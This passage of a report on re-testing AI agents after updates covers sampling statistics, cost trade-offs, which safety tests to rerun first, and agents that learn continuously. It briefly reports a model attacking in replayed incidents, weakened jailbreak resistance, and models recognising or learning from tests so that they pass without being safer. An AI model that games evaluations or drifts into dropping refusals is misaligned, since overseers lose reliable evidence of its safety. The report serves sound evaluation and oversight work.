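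Spreading repeat runs over several days, as Anthropic recommends, makes the average more precise. Suppose runs on the same day vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and conditions on the provider's servers shift all of a day's scores by an amount with a standard deviation of one point. Ten runs on one day would give a standard error of √(1.5²/10 + 1²) = 1.1 points, while two runs on each of five days would give √(1.5²/10 + 1²/5) = 0.65 points. If the old version is still available, running both versions on the same days would remove some of the remaining error.

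**Confirmation.** The evaluator compares the result with a threshold chosen beforehand, updates its status label, and sets the date of the next calendar test.

### When updates arrive faster than tests

Google made Gemini 4 Neon generally available on November 18, 2026. By Artificial Analysis's count, it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon (generally available on November 10) and Hydrogen (November 12). An evaluator who waited a week for Carbon's serving to settle, then spent five days on repeated runs, would still have been testing it when Neon was released.

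Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) reports that Argon disappeared from the Gemini app's menu when Neon launched, about seven weeks after Argon's release. Argon stayed available through the API for longer, but evaluators could compare the two versions in the app only if they had tested Argon before Neon launched.

Cost is the other constraint. MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code cost $2 to $3 per task. At that price, ten runs of a 500-task test cost $10,000 to $15,000, or $40,000 to $60,000 for four models. The first-day check of 150 attempts costs $300 to $450 per model.

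If a test costs $12,500 and the other numbers in the earlier example stay the same, the interval formula gives a best interval of 25 weeks. Argon will have been generally available through the API for only nine weeks when Google begins rerouting its requests. When tests are expensive and models are short-lived, a fixed testing schedule hardly matters, and the evaluator has to choose which releases to test fully.

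A sensible policy is to run the first-day check on every release, and the full test only on models that people are likely to keep using or that did something worrying in the check. Some declines of less than nine points will go unnoticed under this policy, so the evaluator should publish a passed check without presenting it as evidence that the new version is as good as the old one.

### Which safety tests come first

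Safety tests should be rerun before most capability tests, because delaying them can do more harm. The first safety tests to rerun should be those for failures that are severe, that the update could plausibly have affected, and that a few runs can reveal.

Replays of known incidents meet all three conditions. Anthropic's restarts of the Mythos 5 attack showed a clear difference between that model and three others, and a gap that wide takes few restarts to detect. If one version attacked in eight of ten restarts and the other in one of ten, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.005. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the new version may have recognised the scenario or may fail in a different one.

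Tests for jailbreaks and planted instructions come next, because attackers can exploit a new weakness from the day of release. GPT-6.2's lower resistance to jailbreaks is a recent example of such a weakness. Refusal tests are also quick, but they need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Tests of dangerous capabilities usually take longer, and the provider should run them before release. An outside evaluator can start with the capabilities that seem to have improved in the first-day check. Tests for rare failures take longer still because they need hundreds or thousands of trials, so they should start early.

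An average score can't replace any of these tests. The interviewing agent's quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations around its April update, but its rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito caution that each comparison rests on only four batches and that a recording fault may explain some of the failures. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the index would have had no reason to investigate.

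### When an old result may carry over

Repeating every test after every change would waste most of the effort. The table suggests which results an evaluator could keep, depending on what changed. These suggestions are judgements about how agents work, and an evaluator can check them in each case with a small test.

| What changed | Safety tests to run first | Old results that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
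| Safety classifier | Refusals and jailbreaks | Scores on tasks that the classifier never blocks |
| Tools or permissions | Planted instructions and misuse of the new tools | Refusals in conversations without tools |
| Product's system prompt | Refusals and misconduct in that product | API scores that did not use the prompt |
| Model weights | All of the priority tests | None without new evidence |
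| Nothing known, but the horizon has passed | A small, fixed check | All results, if the check finds no change |

An evaluator has the strongest reason to carry a result over when it runs the same model files in the same harness on its own machines. The reason is weaker for a provider's pinned snapshot and very weak for an alias. There is no reason to carry a result over when the provider sends requests for the old name to a different model.

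When a model's weights change, the evaluator needs new evidence about the agent but doesn't always have to repeat the full evaluation. The evaluator could rerun part of the old test as a non-inferiority test, which checks that the updated agent isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The EU's exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" uses similar logic.

Evidence that an agent is dangerous should carry over to its successor more readily than evidence that it is safe. If the old version could break into a well-defended network, it is prudent to assume that the new one can too, until a test shows otherwise. But a record of never deleting protected files is only weak evidence that the new version won't delete them. In either case, the published result should keep the name and date of the version tested.

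### Agents that learn continuously

The plan so far assumes that a model stays fixed between updates, but some future models may learn from their users continuously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) distinguishes this kind of learning, which changes the model's weights, from the memory features many products already have, which look up stored notes. The essay notes that leading models did not yet learn this way at scale.

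The essay's main example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as authorised security work, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when people object. After six months, its original refusal score no longer describes its behaviour, even though nobody attacked it or decided to update it. The essay compares the way such a score loses value over time to decay with a half-life.

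Continuous learning would disrupt most of the sequence above, because there would be no release date to trigger a test and, unless the provider regularly saved copies, no old snapshot to use as a baseline. If the assistant learned separately for each customer, there would also be no single agent to test.

Testing on a fixed schedule would still work, but the tests would have to be more frequent. Suppose learning made the score drift ten times as fast as in the earlier example, at 4 squared points per week. The best interval between tests would fall from 5 weeks to 1.6, but the horizon would fall from 9.5 weeks to less than one. Even at the best interval, the evaluator would be unable to rule out a two-point change for part of every cycle.

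Learning could also push behaviour steadily in one direction, which the formulas don't allow for. At the original drift rate of 0.4, random movement has a standard deviation of four points after 40 weeks. A steady loss of 0.3 points a week would total 12 points over the same period. An evaluator would need to estimate the trend as well as the random drift.

If the model learns from its tests, testing it more often may make it better at passing them without making it safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a saved copy with learning switched off, as long as the provider discarded the results instead of training on them.

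The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what a model learns, separating the parts that control safety from the parts that learn, and replacing one-off approval with continuous monitoring. It also proposes a limit on how far a model may move from the tested version, with an automatic new evaluation if it goes further. This resembles Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger but imposes a stronger duty. None of these ideas is fully developed.
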